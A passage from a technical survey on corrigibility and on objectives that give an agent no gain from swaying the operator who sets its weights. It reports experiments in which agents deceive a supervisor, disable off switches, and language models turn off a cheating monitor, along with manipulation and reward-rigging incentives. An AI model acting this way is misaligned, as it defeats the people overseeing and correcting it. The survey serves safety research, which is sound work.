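| TI-ignoring | speed | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The TI-ignoring robot's scores are the same as if the weights had been fixed before the episode, so it briefs the operator neutrally. These scores are hypothetical, because the operator may still choose speed after a neutral briefing. A robot that values only care should therefore expect 4.2 points, but it plans as if it will get 6, even if it knows the lower figure is accurate. Everitt and colleagues warn that a hypothetical objective can restrict how designers train the agent. If designers rewarded the robot for its actual results,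 scored by its starting weights, it would learn the TI-considering figures and slant the briefing.

The TI-ignoring robot is also indifferent to its operator's judgement. If the briefing slanted towards speed were slightly quicker to deliver than the neutral one, the robot would use the slanted briefing, even though the operator would then be much more likely to choose speed.

That indifference is why an earlier paper favoured the opposite design. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), each action can include a choice of the agent's next utility function, which plays the same role as the weights here. The paper concludes that this power is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that ignores those effects may modify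 itself out of indifference, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result. The two papers address different dangers. Keeping the old goal is safe in the 2016 model because the agent picks its own next goal and nobody is trying to correct a mistake, but it becomes a problem when a person is entitled to change the weights. The later paper therefore bases the choice of design on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

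### When a person's choice breaks the assumptions

All these claims depend on which arrows are missing from the diagram, and a person who chooses the weights can easily add some of them.

The first assumption is that the weights are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The assumption also fails when an operator acts on their choice of weights in other ways, as people who decide that safety matters more usually do. Suppose an operator who chooses care also sends a colleague to help with the unloading. Slanting the briefing towards care raises the probability of this help by 0.2. If the help is worth more than 5 points to a robot with its weight on care, even the TI-ignoring version will slant the briefing.

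The weights must also be uninformative, meaning that they tell the agent nothing about how the world will develop that it can't already infer from the present state and its own action. People often choose weights for reasons the agent doesn't know, for example because they have heard that the road is icy. A TI-considering agent may then want to influence their choice because their reaction could reveal something useful. It might give an alarming briefing to see whether the operator, who knows the road, objects. Claim 2 then fails, because the agent may have aims for the weights other than preserving them. Claim 3 still holds, because a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see the later weights.

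Finally, the reward must be state-based, meaning that the reward at any moment depends on the state of the world and not on the weights then in force. This condition fails if an objective concerns the weights themselves. For example, a designer who wants a robot that needs little supervision might deduct points each time the operator changes its weights. If the deduction were more than 5 points, a TI-ignoring robot with its weight on care would slant the briefing towards care. Objectives such as customer satisfaction are harder to classify, because the opinions that guide a person's choice of weights can also determine their satisfaction. This is one reason the remedies transfer poorly to recommender systems.

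Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often hold only in part, and recommend judging case by case how much this matters.

### Which learning algorithms ignore change

Most designers choose a learning algorithm without explicitly choosing between the two kinds of planning. The algorithm may determine which kind the agent uses without the designers noticing. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms on a closely related problem, in which something overrides the agent so that it takes a different action from the one its policy selected.

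Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. Sarsa replaces that best action with the one the agent's policy takes next. When a supervisor can override the policy, it is ambiguous which action counts as the next one, so Langlois and Everitt tested two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would have taken, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries whole policies and favours those that collect the most reward.

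Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa provably learn the values of a world without overrides if they keep trying every action in every state and, for Virtual Sarsa, if the policy also settles on the actions it rates highest. Both therefore ignore the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa takes account of future overrides but not of an override of its present action, and in some environments it has no stable solution. The evolution strategy can respond to both kinds of override because it compares policies only by the reward they receive.

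In their main experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task as intended earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one more point in each case. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, with a 3-point penalty. Two other environments came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small safety tests. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

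| Algorithm | Simulated oversight | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters the real task, exploits the flaw everywhere and is stopped | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves honestly in simulation, exploits the flaw in the real task | Yes | No |

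In the oversight task, each algorithm ended with the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. In the off-switch task, individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies during training, probably because the learning rate was fixed. The evolution strategy earned the most in the oversight task by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are still preferable there because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. The whisky test shows a drawback of these agents, since an agent that ignores its off switch when planning also ignores damage to itself.

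Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether its estimate of the future uses the agent's intended next action or the one that happens. *AI Safety Gridworlds* instead distinguished off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, from on-policy ones such as Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

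Langlois and Everitt changed the agent's actions, not its objective weights, so any conclusion about weights is an inference from their work. Everitt and colleagues cautiously suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. The weight-conditioned network that Abels and colleagues trained on changing ore prices seems to belong with Q-learning. When it updates its estimate for a weighting w, it picks the best next action under w and uses that action's value under w, even if the real weights have changed by the next step. It therefore learns to plan as if current prices will last.

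A small change in how the designer represents these changes could undo this. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the designer recorded the drunken stumbling as part of how the world works instead of as an override. Similarly, a designer could add the current weights to the environment's state, treat the operator's changes to them as ordinary transitions, and compute each reward from the weights in that state. Q-learning would then learn how its actions affect future weights and would value those actions using the weights that result. This is realised-weight scoring, even though the learning rule is the same.

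### What ignoring change costs

An agent that doesn't resist a new choice of weights may also be poorly prepared to carry it out. Suppose the reservoir's operators always put more weight on flood safety when the autumn rains begin. A TI-ignoring agent with its weight on power keeps the lake high until the weights change, when it may be too late to lower the water safely. A TI-considering agent anticipates the change but has no incentive to prepare for it, because its current weights count the extra caution as a loss. It would prefer to persuade the operators not to make the change.

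To prepare for the operators' future wishes, an agent needs an objective that includes those wishes without rewarding it for shaping them. Direct learning and counterfactual objectives, covered in the next section, attempt this. Everitt and colleagues expect agents with these objectives to be more careful about side effects because they can plan for several possible reward functions at once.

TI-ignoring agents also have no reason to keep the operator's controls working. The delivery robot will take a shorter route even if it leads out of radio range. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by ranking obeying commands and keeping the off switch within reach above the task, which the agent pursues only as far as those objectives allow. A similar rule for weights could reward the robot for keeping the controls usable without giving it extra reward for any particular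 setting.

### Goals that accept updates

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist correction. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a recipe for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one, and it resembles TI-ignoring planning with one practical addition. The agent gets an explicit option to refuse an update at no cost. Its reward for an action a is then

predicted value of a if it refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

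where the predicted value is measured by the original goal and δ is a small bonus. Because refusing is free, the agent gains nothing by spending effort to stop people from requesting updates. Because its reward for the action itself is the same whether or not it refuses, the bonus is enough to make it accept. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing the action and before carrying it out, so changing its goal afterwards cannot raise it.

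When the delivery robot's weight is on care, a neutral briefing is worth 6 + δ if the robot accepts the operator's choice, and a briefing slanted either way is worth 5 + δ. So the robot briefs neutrally and accepts whatever the operator decides. Hudson proves that the recipe yields a corrigible goal whenever the original goal places no value on its own survival. If the outcomes of an action also don't depend on which goal the agent holds, the recipe does not reduce performance before the first update request.

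Hudson tested the idea in a grid world where an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in about 90% of cases, close to the maximum possible. Ordinary agents, and agents with an added reward for shutting down, accepted in fewer than 10%. Agents without the ability to refuse did no better. In 63% to 80% of runs, depending on the layout, they detoured to press a button that blocked the requests. Removing an agent's ability to reject a new setting can therefore teach it to stop people from requesting one.

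In a further test, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed the cheating. With the ordinary goal of passing the tests, models that knew they could disable the monitor did so in 73% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they did so in 1%. They still cheated about 90% of the time, because the recipe makes a goal correctable but not necessarily good. Hudson did not train the models on the transformed goal, so the test shows only how they respond to a description of it.

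The recipe discourages blocking an update only if blocking has some downside for the agent, so Hudson advises building update systems that have at least a slight downside to disrupt. An engineer can arrange that for a button or a network connection. It is much harder to arrange for persuasion, because a slanted briefing may take no more effort to write than a neutral one.

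## Causal analysis: objectives under which swaying the choice brings no gain

An agent that plans as if its weights will never change has no reason to influence the person choosing them, but it is unprepared for their choice. Other designs let the agent anticipate the choice but change how the choice affects its score. The agent can treat the choice as evidence, use the weights the person would have chosen without its influence, receive compensation for any change of weights, or ignore the effects its actions have through the person.

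### Learning an objective or rigging it

An agent that gets its objective from a person may be learning what that person wants or choosing its own objective with the person's unwitting help. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) showed how to prevent such self-serving choices in agents that assign probabilities to several possible utility functions, though he warned that this requirement might be too restrictive.

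Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later gave exact definitions in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* and illustrated them with a child who asks a parent for career advice. The parent says "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts that goal for good. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy. A child who has adopted banking gets 10 points from it, while a child who has adopted medicine gets 1 point from medicine. The child can ask either parent, but only one answer counts.

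Suppose first that the parents always agree. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand, and Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Formally, the probability of each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations comes entirely from the agent's beliefs about its environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has a one-half chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks, so its choice of parent can't make either career more likely. A learning process is unriggable if the expected value of the reward function the agent ends up with is the same under every policy. The child's learning process meets this condition but is still influenceable, because when the parents would give different answers, the child's choice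 of parent determines its career.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the learning process is riggable. The delivery robot's learning process is also riggable, because its operator chooses speed with probability 0.3, 0.8 or 0.1 depending on the briefing. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the normal case, writing that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable.

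Rigging can make an agent accept a result that is worse under every objective it might adopt. If asking the mother lowered the child's score by a point in either career, the child would still ask her, because that would score 9 and asking the father would score only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to lower its reward on all its possible objectives. Any riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some reassignment of its reward functions. The delivery robot makes a milder sacrifice when it gives up a point on both speed and care to slant its briefing.

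However, unriggability alone is a weak protection. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

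Objective weights create a similar problem, because the delivery robot gains when operators choose extreme weights. If it could turn operators who weight both objectives equally into operators who care about only one, it would gain 3 points on average without changing the average weight on either objective.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart for the independent parents gives the child 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical reward if both parents favour banking. If they disagree, it gives an equal mixture of the two rewards. A child who hears "banker" from one parent does not know what the other would say, and averaging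 over the two possibilities gives exactly the banking reward.

The chess player still swaps the rewards, so the equivalence doesn't make the behaviour desirable. The odd coefficients also cause problems when designers use the same algebra to repair a riggable process. After a briefing slanted towards speed, the repair would move 0.5 of weight from speed to care to cancel the slant's average effect. The robot would then expect 4.8 points from that slant and 7.2 from a neutral briefing, so it would brief neutrally. But if it slanted the briefing by mistake and the operator still chose care, its weights would be −0.5 on speed and 1.5 on care, so it would value slowness for its own sake.

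### Treating the choice as evidence

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to assume that the person already has a true weighting w*, which the agent cannot affect, and that their choice is evidence about it. The agent maximises its expected score under w* and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(w* | choice, briefing) ∝ P(choice | w*, briefing) × P(w*)

Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. They conclude that such an agent's only instrumental goal for the person's choices is to make them more informative about w*. This requires the person's choices to meet assumptions like the three behind current-weight scoring.

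In the briefing example, suppose that three operators in ten truly want speed, that a neutral briefing lets everyone choose what they want, and that a slant changes minds only in its own direction. A neutral briefing is then worth 7.2 points as before. After a slant towards speed, eight operators in ten choose speed, but only three of those eight want it. The robot's belief that such an operator wants speed is 0.375, at which the fast and careful runs are both worth 3.75. Its expected score is

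0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 3.2

A slant towards care gives 4.2 by the same method. The robot could also get 4.2 by never asking and always making the careful run. A slant towards speed is worth exactly 4.2 before its cost is subtracted, so it makes the operator's answer useless to the robot.

The value of a truthful answer is also dangerous. Here it is 3 points (7.2 minus 4.2), so the robot would give up any smaller amount to get one. Annoying the operator lowers the plan's score only if one of the objectives covers it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences.

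An agent that is nearly certain of w* may not ask the person about it. If only one operator in a hundred wanted speed, a truthful answer would be worth 0.1 points, and the robot would skip the question if the time spent asking lost it more than that. The same limit applies to the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent lets a person switch it off because the person's decision is evidence that continuing would be bad. According to *The Veto Variable*, this deference weakens if the agent is overconfident or if the person's decisions are too irrational to serve as evidence.

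More recent work has found that even good goals and genuine uncertainty may not be enough to make an agent defer to a human when the two have different information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a generalisation of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* notes that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can also reduce the agent's incentive to wait for the human.

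The most serious weakness is the term P(choice | w*, briefing), which describes how people with given wishes respond to a briefing. Nobody observes w*, so the agent can't learn this term from experience within the model, and the designer has to supply it. A common suggestion is to assume that people choose roughly rationally. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't cover choices the agent has tampered with, because those need not be rational.

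Suppose the designer tells the robot to take every choice at face value. If the robot also believes that briefings make no difference, it expects a score of 6.2 from either slant and briefs neutrally. But if it learns from experience that a slant raises the share of speed choices to 0.8 and still takes each choice at face value, its expected score for that slant is 8.2 again. The process is then riggable, even though the objective is nominally direct learning. A wrong model can also lead the robot to dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative.

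Inference of this kind also takes a lot of computation. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2014 proof that choosing the best way to help someone with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, and so intractable in general, even in a deterministic environment. The same paper describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 method that gave effective help in a *Minecraft* environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Inferring a few weights should be far easier, so computation seems a smaller obstacle than the model of the person.

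### Using the weights a person would have chosen

Designers can avoid having to model w* by scoring the agent with counterfactual weights, those the person would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless reference policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in the envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. An agent told to maximise what someone would have written there if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by writing, because its own message doesn't change what would otherwise have been inside. For a reference policy π, the probability of a reward function in an environment μ is

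P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right, so this turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot decides who gets an over-18 wristband, and it loses a point if it asks for identification or a human has to correct its decision. Humans check one attendee in a hundred. Later the robot serves drinks, earning a point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and losing one for each it gives to someone without. The wristband works like a choice of weights, because it determines whether serving someone a drink earns or loses the robot a point.

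Half the attendees are adults, and people look their age two times in three. If the robot hands out wristbands by appearance, it expects about 0.50 points per attendee. If it gives everyone a wristband, it expects 0.99, so it does that. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead score each drink by whether the attendee would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The best policy is then to give wristbands and drinks only to people the robot believes are adults. Checking everyone would be a poor policy to follow, but here it is used only as a reference for scoring.

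For the delivery robot, the obvious reference is a neutral briefing. If "would have chosen speed after a neutral briefing" replaces "truly wants speed" in the calculation, the scores are the same as under direct learning, 7.2 for the neutral briefing and 3.2 and 4.2 for the slanted ones. The advantage is that the robot can learn how briefings affect choices by observing people's choices, provided that people respond the same way in the actual case and the imagined one.

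Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world based on the career example. Money lay north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope south of it. The father was one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and the agent lost 0.1 points each turn. An agent that had asked neither parent used an even mixture of the two reward functions. The reference policy was to walk to the mother, so what she would say set the counterfactual agent's goal. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 runs of each setup.

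| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either one | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

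The scoring method favours the counterfactual agent because it counts the mother's answer as correct, especially in the third row. By its own measure, the ordinary agent scores 5.2 there. The second row is stronger evidence, because both parents agree and the ordinary agent's environment leaves no doubt about what they would say. An even mixture of two reward functions is equivalent to objective weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The ordinary agent credits itself with 4.9 points under those weights and preserves the weights by avoiding anyone who would change them, which in a real deployment would mean avoiding a review.

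Counterfactual weights have a serious drawback for run-time choice. The agent may ignore changes people make in response to what it did, although the review-and-adjust cycle exists to allow such changes. Suppose the delivery robot clips a school fence, and its operator, who had chosen speed, moves all the weight to care. Under the reference policy, the fence would still be standing and the operator would have kept the weight on speed, so the robot carries on as before. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such agents may ignore real updates, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method does not suit cases where people are supposed to have actual control.

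As a fallback, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent use uninfluenceable learning for its objective but ignore, when planning, any future change to the learning method itself. If the method causes problems, people can replace it with one that simply accepts the weights they enter, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a way to use actual human decisions. They prove that if an agent gets a constant reward whenever some event happens, and can't affect the event's probability, it behaves as if the event were impossible. In the concert example, if the robot earns its usual rewards only for attendees whom a human checks, it acts as if a human will check everyone.

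A similar scheme could work for briefings. On one trip in a hundred, chosen at random, a colleague could privately give the operator a neutral briefing after the robot's own. If that erased any slant, and if only those trips earned reward, the robot would compare 7.2 for briefing neutrally with 6.2 for slanting either way. The robot must not be able to tell which trips these are, or it would have no reason to do the others well. It would also learn slowly, since it would learn nothing from 99 trips in 100.

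### Compensating the agent for a change

Designers can also make the agent indifferent to the choice by adding a compensating reward, rather than by changing which weights count. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied agents with a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and passes this behaviour on to any subsystems it builds. They concluded that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements.

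Armstrong and O'Rourke give a formula for compensation when a goal changes at a known time. Immediately after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward

C = V*(old goal) − V(new goal)

where V* is the best expected future score under the old goal and V is what the agent's own policy should earn from then on under the new one. The new goal's rewards and the subtracted term cancel in expectation, so beforehand the agent expects V*(old goal) whatever happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it acts optimally for the old goal until the change and for the new goal afterwards. If the delivery robot starts with its weight on care, it expects 6 points from a neutral briefing and 5 from either slant. These are also the scores of a TI-ignoring robot, but the compensated robot can foresee the change perfectly well.

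A simpler version of the objective leaves out the old weights and subtracts from the agent's score f(w), the best attainable score under the weights w that the operator chooses. The agent then scores 10 − 10 = 0 for a fast run when the operator chooses speed, and 6 − 6 = 0 for a careful run when the operator chooses care. A neutral briefing is therefore worth 0, and a briefing slanted either way is worth −1. This score is the negative of the regret that Abels and colleagues measured in their mining task, which suggests a practical way to train an agent on this objective.

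This removes the gain from influencing the operator, but also any gain from informing them. If a slanted briefing were as easy to deliver as a neutral one, both would score 0. If the road were icy and a warning took time worth half a point, the robot would keep quiet. Similarly, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A fully indifferent agent would have no reason to do so.

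The subtraction also has to be accurate. If the designers underestimated the best fast run by 3 points, the robot would keep a surplus of 3 whenever speed was chosen. A neutral briefing would be worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and one slanted towards speed would be worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, so the robot would slant the briefing. Any underestimate above 2 points has this effect. In complex tasks, where nobody knows the best attainable score for each weighting, the agent would have an incentive to find the weights whose scores the designers had underestimated most.

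The effect of compensation also depends on when the designers calculate the best attainable score. Suppose the robot has already packed its load for a fast run, which lowers the best remaining careful run from 6 points to 2. If the designers subtract what is still attainable when the operator chooses, the packing doesn't lower the robot's final score, so the robot has no reason to prepare for a choice of care. If they subtract what was attainable at the start, the packing does lower its score, because a choice of care now gives 2 − 6 = −4. The robot then expects −2.8 from a neutral briefing and −1.8 from one slanted towards speed, so it again gains by slanting. In this example, compensation can therefore encourage preparation or remove the gain from influence, but not both.

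Finally, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the corrective term, so it has no incentive to keep the compensation. To make the term more stable, they suggest cancelling all but a small fraction ε of the new goal's value. This restores a little of the original incentive to influence the choice. With ε at 0.1, the slant towards speed would gain the robot 0.2 points through the operator's choice, and the robot would use it if slanting lost it fewer than 0.2 points elsewhere.

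Later proposals aim for the same indifference without compensating the agent. Hudson describes one by Thornley (2025), in which an agent compares possible histories only if they have the same length, and so won't give anything up to avoid being shut down. A similar rule for weights would compare briefings only across cases where the operator makes the same choice. The neutral briefing then scores 10 against 9 if the operator chooses speed, and 6 against 5 if the operator chooses care. Hudson objects that Thornley's method can reduce performance and that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Similarly, a robot following the rule for weights might prepare carefully for a choice its operator would almost never make.

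### Leaving out effects that run through the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a causal diagram to address the problem. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Their standard example is a person's political beliefs, and an operator's choice of weights could be another. The designers then train the agent only on the effects of its actions that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part.

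Let Z be the delicate variable and ā a default action. Under this path-specific objective, the score of an action a is U_{a, Z(ā)}, the utility of a with Z held at the value it would have taken after ā. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the path-specific objective has no such incentive on Z.

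When the default is a neutral briefing, every calculation uses a 0.3 probability that the operator chooses speed, so slanting the briefing only loses the agent a point. The table compares this result with those for the other objectives.

| How the designers score the robot | Neutral | Slanted to speed | Slanted to care |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the weights the operator chooses | 7.2 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| By true weights inferred from the choice | 7.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
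| By the choice after a neutral briefing | 7.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| By the chosen weights, minus the best attainable score | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| By a path-specific objective | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Slanting loses the robot fewer points under the path-specific objective than under the two inferential ones because that objective is calculated as if the robot will see an undisturbed choice, so slanting hides no information from it. If slanting carries no penalty of its own, the robot that infers true or counterfactual weights still prefers a neutral briefing by at least 2 points, while the compensated and path-specific robots are indifferent between the briefings.

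Unlike a robot with counterfactual weights, the path-specific robot responds to real corrections. At every step, it starts from the current situation and ignores only the influence of its next actions. If it clips the fence and its operator then moves the weight to care, it makes careful runs from then on.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. A path-specific agent, for which the person's position is marked as delicate and held fixed in the calculation, takes the long path and earns 1. The experimenters then made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. After an accidental push,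 it took the short path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. On a scale that subtracts 11 points for pushing, the ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the version with random actions 0.9.

In this small world, designers could penalise pushing, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody can write down the right penalty. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also tried it on a simulated recommender system, built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike in 2020. Ten types of user receive articles on ten topics. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics the system shows them. Twenty copies of the system learn in parallel, and every ten steps the most successful copies replace the least successful. This selection favours copies that make their users' tastes more predictable.

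The experimenters marked preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They tried three estimates of how preferences would have developed without the system's influence. One simulated a recommender that picks topics at random, another assumed that each user's favourite topic gets slightly more popular at every step, and the last froze preferences at their initial values. Over 100 runs of each variant, all three slowed the drift in preferences, and the simulated random recommender did slightly better. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or changed the growth of loyalty, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

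Farquhar and colleagues also show that several earlier remedies fit the same formula with different estimates of Z. Current-weight scoring freezes the weights at their present value, while counterfactual weights come from a reference policy. These remedies share the limitation that experiments alone cannot establish path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Nobody can observe what a slanted briefing does to everything else while the operator chooses as if the briefing had been neutral, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. A poor estimate still removes the incentive if it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it may train the agent for operators unlike the real ones.

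### Influence without an incentive

In the recommender experiment, the path-specific objective removed the reward for changing users' preferences, but the preferences still drifted. Users always became more interested in the topics they saw, so even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender caused more because it repeatedly showed each user the same topics.

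The formal results do not rule out influence as a side effect, because side effects do not count as instrumental control incentives. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A system that only wants to interest this user will radicalise them as reliably as one that sets out to do so. Similarly, the delivery robot could influence its operator without giving any briefings, if watching one fast, successful delivery after another makes the operator care less about caution.

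Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the environment is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with computer security, where making someone type out a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. People's opinions might likewise be easy to manipulate on purpose but hard to damage by accident. A single counterexample can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

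They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are influenced by many sources and can think for themselves. An operator who hears about the roads only from the robot has much less protection. Designers would have to measure how much the robot sways such operators, for instance by comparing their choices with those of operators briefed by a colleague.

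## Formal models of people whose preferences the agent can change

A delivery robot that never tries to win its operator over may still leave them wanting different things after a few months together. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which the person changes along with the world. They call it a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the agent's conduct, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The rule for what happens next becomes

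T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action a can change the person as well as the world s. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps at which the person is in some other state. People do have such opinions. Someone sober may care a great deal about what an assistant does for them when they are drunk.

Weights set at run time fit the model easily, though Carroll and colleagues don't discuss them. Let w(θ) be the weighting that a person in state θ would enter, and let R_θ be w(θ)·r, where r lists the reward on each objective. The chosen weights then depend on θ, so an agent that changes θ can change the weights. Carroll and colleagues compare choosing a scoring rule in their model to combining several objectives into one total. The difference is that in their model the agent's actions help determine which reward functions the person comes to have.

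Weights understood this way can reflect beliefs as well as settled values. An operator who puts more weight on care after hearing about ice on the road has changed a belief, but the model can still record this as a change in θ. Direct learning, described earlier, assumes that one true weighting w* lies behind all such changes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this approach as a partial solution when people are learning what they want. But people also change through drift, deliberate choice or transformation, and then their new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones. In those cases the operator's choice may not be evidence of any fixed w*.

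### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the agent does nothing at every step. Left alone, a person passes through some sequence of states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and each possible sequence has a probability. A policy π influences the person if it changes these probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

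A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive in that it includes side effects. For example, an agent whose only goal was to act unpredictably would have an incentive for influence if unpredictable behaviour made people anxious. Carroll and colleagues include side effects because they doubt that these are usually harmless. The definition is narrower in another respect. When the delivery robot lost 3 points for slanting a briefing, it had an instrumental control incentive on its operator's choice but did best with a neutral briefing. If briefing neutrally counts as inaction, the robot has no incentive for influence under the new definition.

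Their main example concerns a man named Bob and a recommender system. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives −100 to any step on which the system shows him conspiracies and 10 to any step on which it leaves him alone. As a believer he gives 100 and −100. Under real-time scoring, which is realised-weight scoring applied step by step, each step counts as Bob judges it at the time. Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

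do nothing: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

show conspiracies: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing conspiracies earns 0. Over three or more steps, the best policy always shows conspiracies. Initial scoring instead applies natural Bob's reward function to all three steps, so doing nothing still earns 30, showing conspiracies earns −300, and the system does nothing.

Carroll and colleagues argue that natural Bob could not settle the matter by giving the first step far less than −100, even if that better reflected his dread of becoming a believer for years. The believer could raise his own scores to make the conversion worthwhile again, and the two would go on adjusting their scores forever. Real-time scoring also assumes that one can add up scores from different states of mind. In another of their examples, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in the natural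 state, and 25 and 20 in the influenced state. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but real-time scoring favours influence at every step except the last, because the person scores both options higher once influenced. The delivery robot had a similar reason to favour whichever objective its designers had scaled up.

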